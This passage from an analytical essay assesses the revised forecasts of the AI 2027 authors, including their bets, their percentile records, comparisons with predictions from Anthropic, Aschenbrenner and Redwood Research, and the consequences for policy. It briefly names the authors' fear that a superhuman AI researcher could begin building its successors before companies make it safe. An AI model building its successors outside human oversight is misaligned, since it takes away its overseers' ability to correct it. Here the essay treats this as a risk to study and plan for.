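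The number of forecasts is also a problem, because the authors can find one to match many different outcomes without moving the goalposts. Since April 2025, they have published dates for SC, AC, SAR, AGI and superintelligence, some from models and some from their own judgement, and two or three people have given different answers to the same question. If AI automates coding in 2027, they can point to the scenario; if in 2030, to Lifland's forecast of April 2025; and if in 2032, to his forecast of December 2025.

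This objection is stronger than the charge that they changed their definitions, because it would apply even if every definition had stayed the same. The remedy is to score all the forecasts, including those people would later prefer not to quote, and to give more weight to the ones that went longer without revision.

### The authors' defence

Readers can score all the forecasts because the authors kept the old numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic left their April 2025 results in the same table as the corrected ones from May, next to FutureSearch's later dates. They dated their corrections, including a change to one 90th percentile from 2050 to "after 2050" four days after publication. They published the code for their simulation. The project's website keeps dated pages of past forecasts, and the November update links to the August page it contradicts.

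The direction of the revisions also supports the defence, because authors who only wanted to keep people alarmed had little reason to announce later dates throughout 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and Kokotajlo had indeed listed in December what would make his forecast earlier or later.

They also accepted bets that later changes of wording can't affect. Diego Basch, a sceptic, bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the SC milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as the judge. The authors should expect to profit only if SC is more than 50% likely by then. The bet was roughly fair by Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2028, but bad by Lifland's forecast of 2030. Because it uses the original milestone, the authors could be right about an SAR in 2027 and still lose if the AI is too slow or too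 expensive to be an SC by the deadline.

Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*. He pays $800 if, as of April 2028, *AI 2027* has been at least as accurate, and receives $100 if it hasn't, so the authors profit on average if their chance of winning is above one in nine. The stakes are too small to give anyone much financial reason to be careful, but both bets have a date and a judge who is not one of the authors.

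The defence is strongest against the charge of concealment, because readers can reconstruct nearly every change, and for SC the authors did the conversion for them. It is weaker on clarity, because readers have to find footnotes, a forum comment and a note near the end of a long post to learn what a date refers to.

### Whether two or three years should change the policy

When to start on a policy depends on how long it will take. Suppose an international agreement begun in August 2026 would take three years to negotiate and put into effect. Linear interpolation between the percentiles Kokotajlo and Lifland published that month gives the chance that AC would arrive first as about 79% on Kokotajlo's forecast and 44% on Lifland's. Their medians were more than two years apart, but both chances are high enough to justify starting at once. Even on Lifland's forecast of December 2025, when his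 dates were near their latest, a three-year agreement begun then would have had about a 22% chance of being finished only after AC arrived.

A pause is different because its benefits depend on what researchers can do with the extra time. If an SAR is a year away, they can study systems much like the ones that will matter. If it is six years away, they may spend the pause on models that will soon be obsolete, and governments may find it harder to impose a second pause. One argument in the November update also depends on when an SAR arrives. Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a company trains an SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. A few more years would give companies time to improve their security.

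Some writers doubt that the exact date matters much. The economics writer Noah Smith said he was agnostic about a sudden takeoff when he introduced the futurist Ramez Naam's article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) on his own blog. He expected AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon either way, and thought the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not an explosion happened in 2027. That is a good reason to prepare for very capable AI, but it doesn't address the authors' main fear, that companies will not have time to make an SAR safe before it starts building its successors. How much time they have depends heavily on the pace of AI progress.

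Mowshowitz's standard is that a plan should work whether or not the decisive events come in 2027. By that standard, a campaign that tells governments to act because an SAR is coming that year takes a risk. If none has arrived when 2028 begins, officials may dismiss the next warning too, even if the danger is closer by then.

### Other forecasts of 2027

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, also named 2027, calling AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated from the growth in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The phrase could mean 20% or 60%, so it will be hard to score whatever happens.

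Anthropic made a firmer statement in March 2025, in its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable. Anthropic had given no probability, and its language ranged from "we expect" to "could", so the article assumed about 50%. It proposed counting the prediction as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not automate AI research, remote scientific work in most fields or most remote office jobs. Its own estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%.

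Anthropic had also published few predictions that anyone could check along the way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research thought this had not come true, though it called the situation complicated. To fill in the missing predictions, Redwood compressed the *AI 2027* timetable to 60% of its length. On the resulting timetable, AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast in June 2026 and five times as fast in September, and fully automates their work in December.

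The evidence since then is mixed. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold coding uplift in August 2026 is well behind that path, while the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff polls in October is ahead of it. But the exercise shows the advantage of the authors' record-keeping, since Redwood Research needed their timetable to test someone else's forecast.

The authors look less consistent than Anthropic because they published percentiles, which made every change of mind visible. Anthropic could have become half as confident between March and September 2025 without having to change its statement.

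### The authors' standing in 2026

Sceptics still use the scenario as a reference point despite the revisions. In September 2026, Naam compared measured progress with it and titled one part of his argument "The Real World Looks Nothing Like METR or AI 2027". He calculated that AI's ability to improve itself would have to be five to ten times stronger for self-improvement to sustain itself, let alone run away. But he also wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be doing the same. He saw no signs of acceleration. About six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

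Williams (2026), a self-described sceptic, went further in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writing that the record on AI capabilities seemed to favour people who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July 2025. He also thought Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had held up surprisingly well.

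Neither of those examples concerns the dates in *AI 2027*, so Williams is praising the authors' sense of direction. He thought the best sceptical arguments could show only that the authors were wrong about speed and scale. A timeline is a forecast of speed, so a reader can accept everything Williams wrote and still think 2027 is a bad guess.

People closer to the authors complain about how the authors update their forecasts. Mowshowitz thought they had been slow to update, though he added that "past predictive failures are not what is important". Tadepalli thought people were now updating too fast. Both treated the November update as needing a detailed answer, and neither claimed that the authors had changed definitions to protect an old forecast. Tadepalli's objection about the step from SAR to AGI is still a reason not to count success on one milestone as success on another.

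The effect on policymakers is harder to judge. In November 2025, when the forecasts were moving later, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was reportedly angry at having been misled. A year later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Defense One, a trade publication for people who work on national security, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Someone who follows AI only through the press could have read in January of a delay to 2034 and in November of a possible arrival in 2027.
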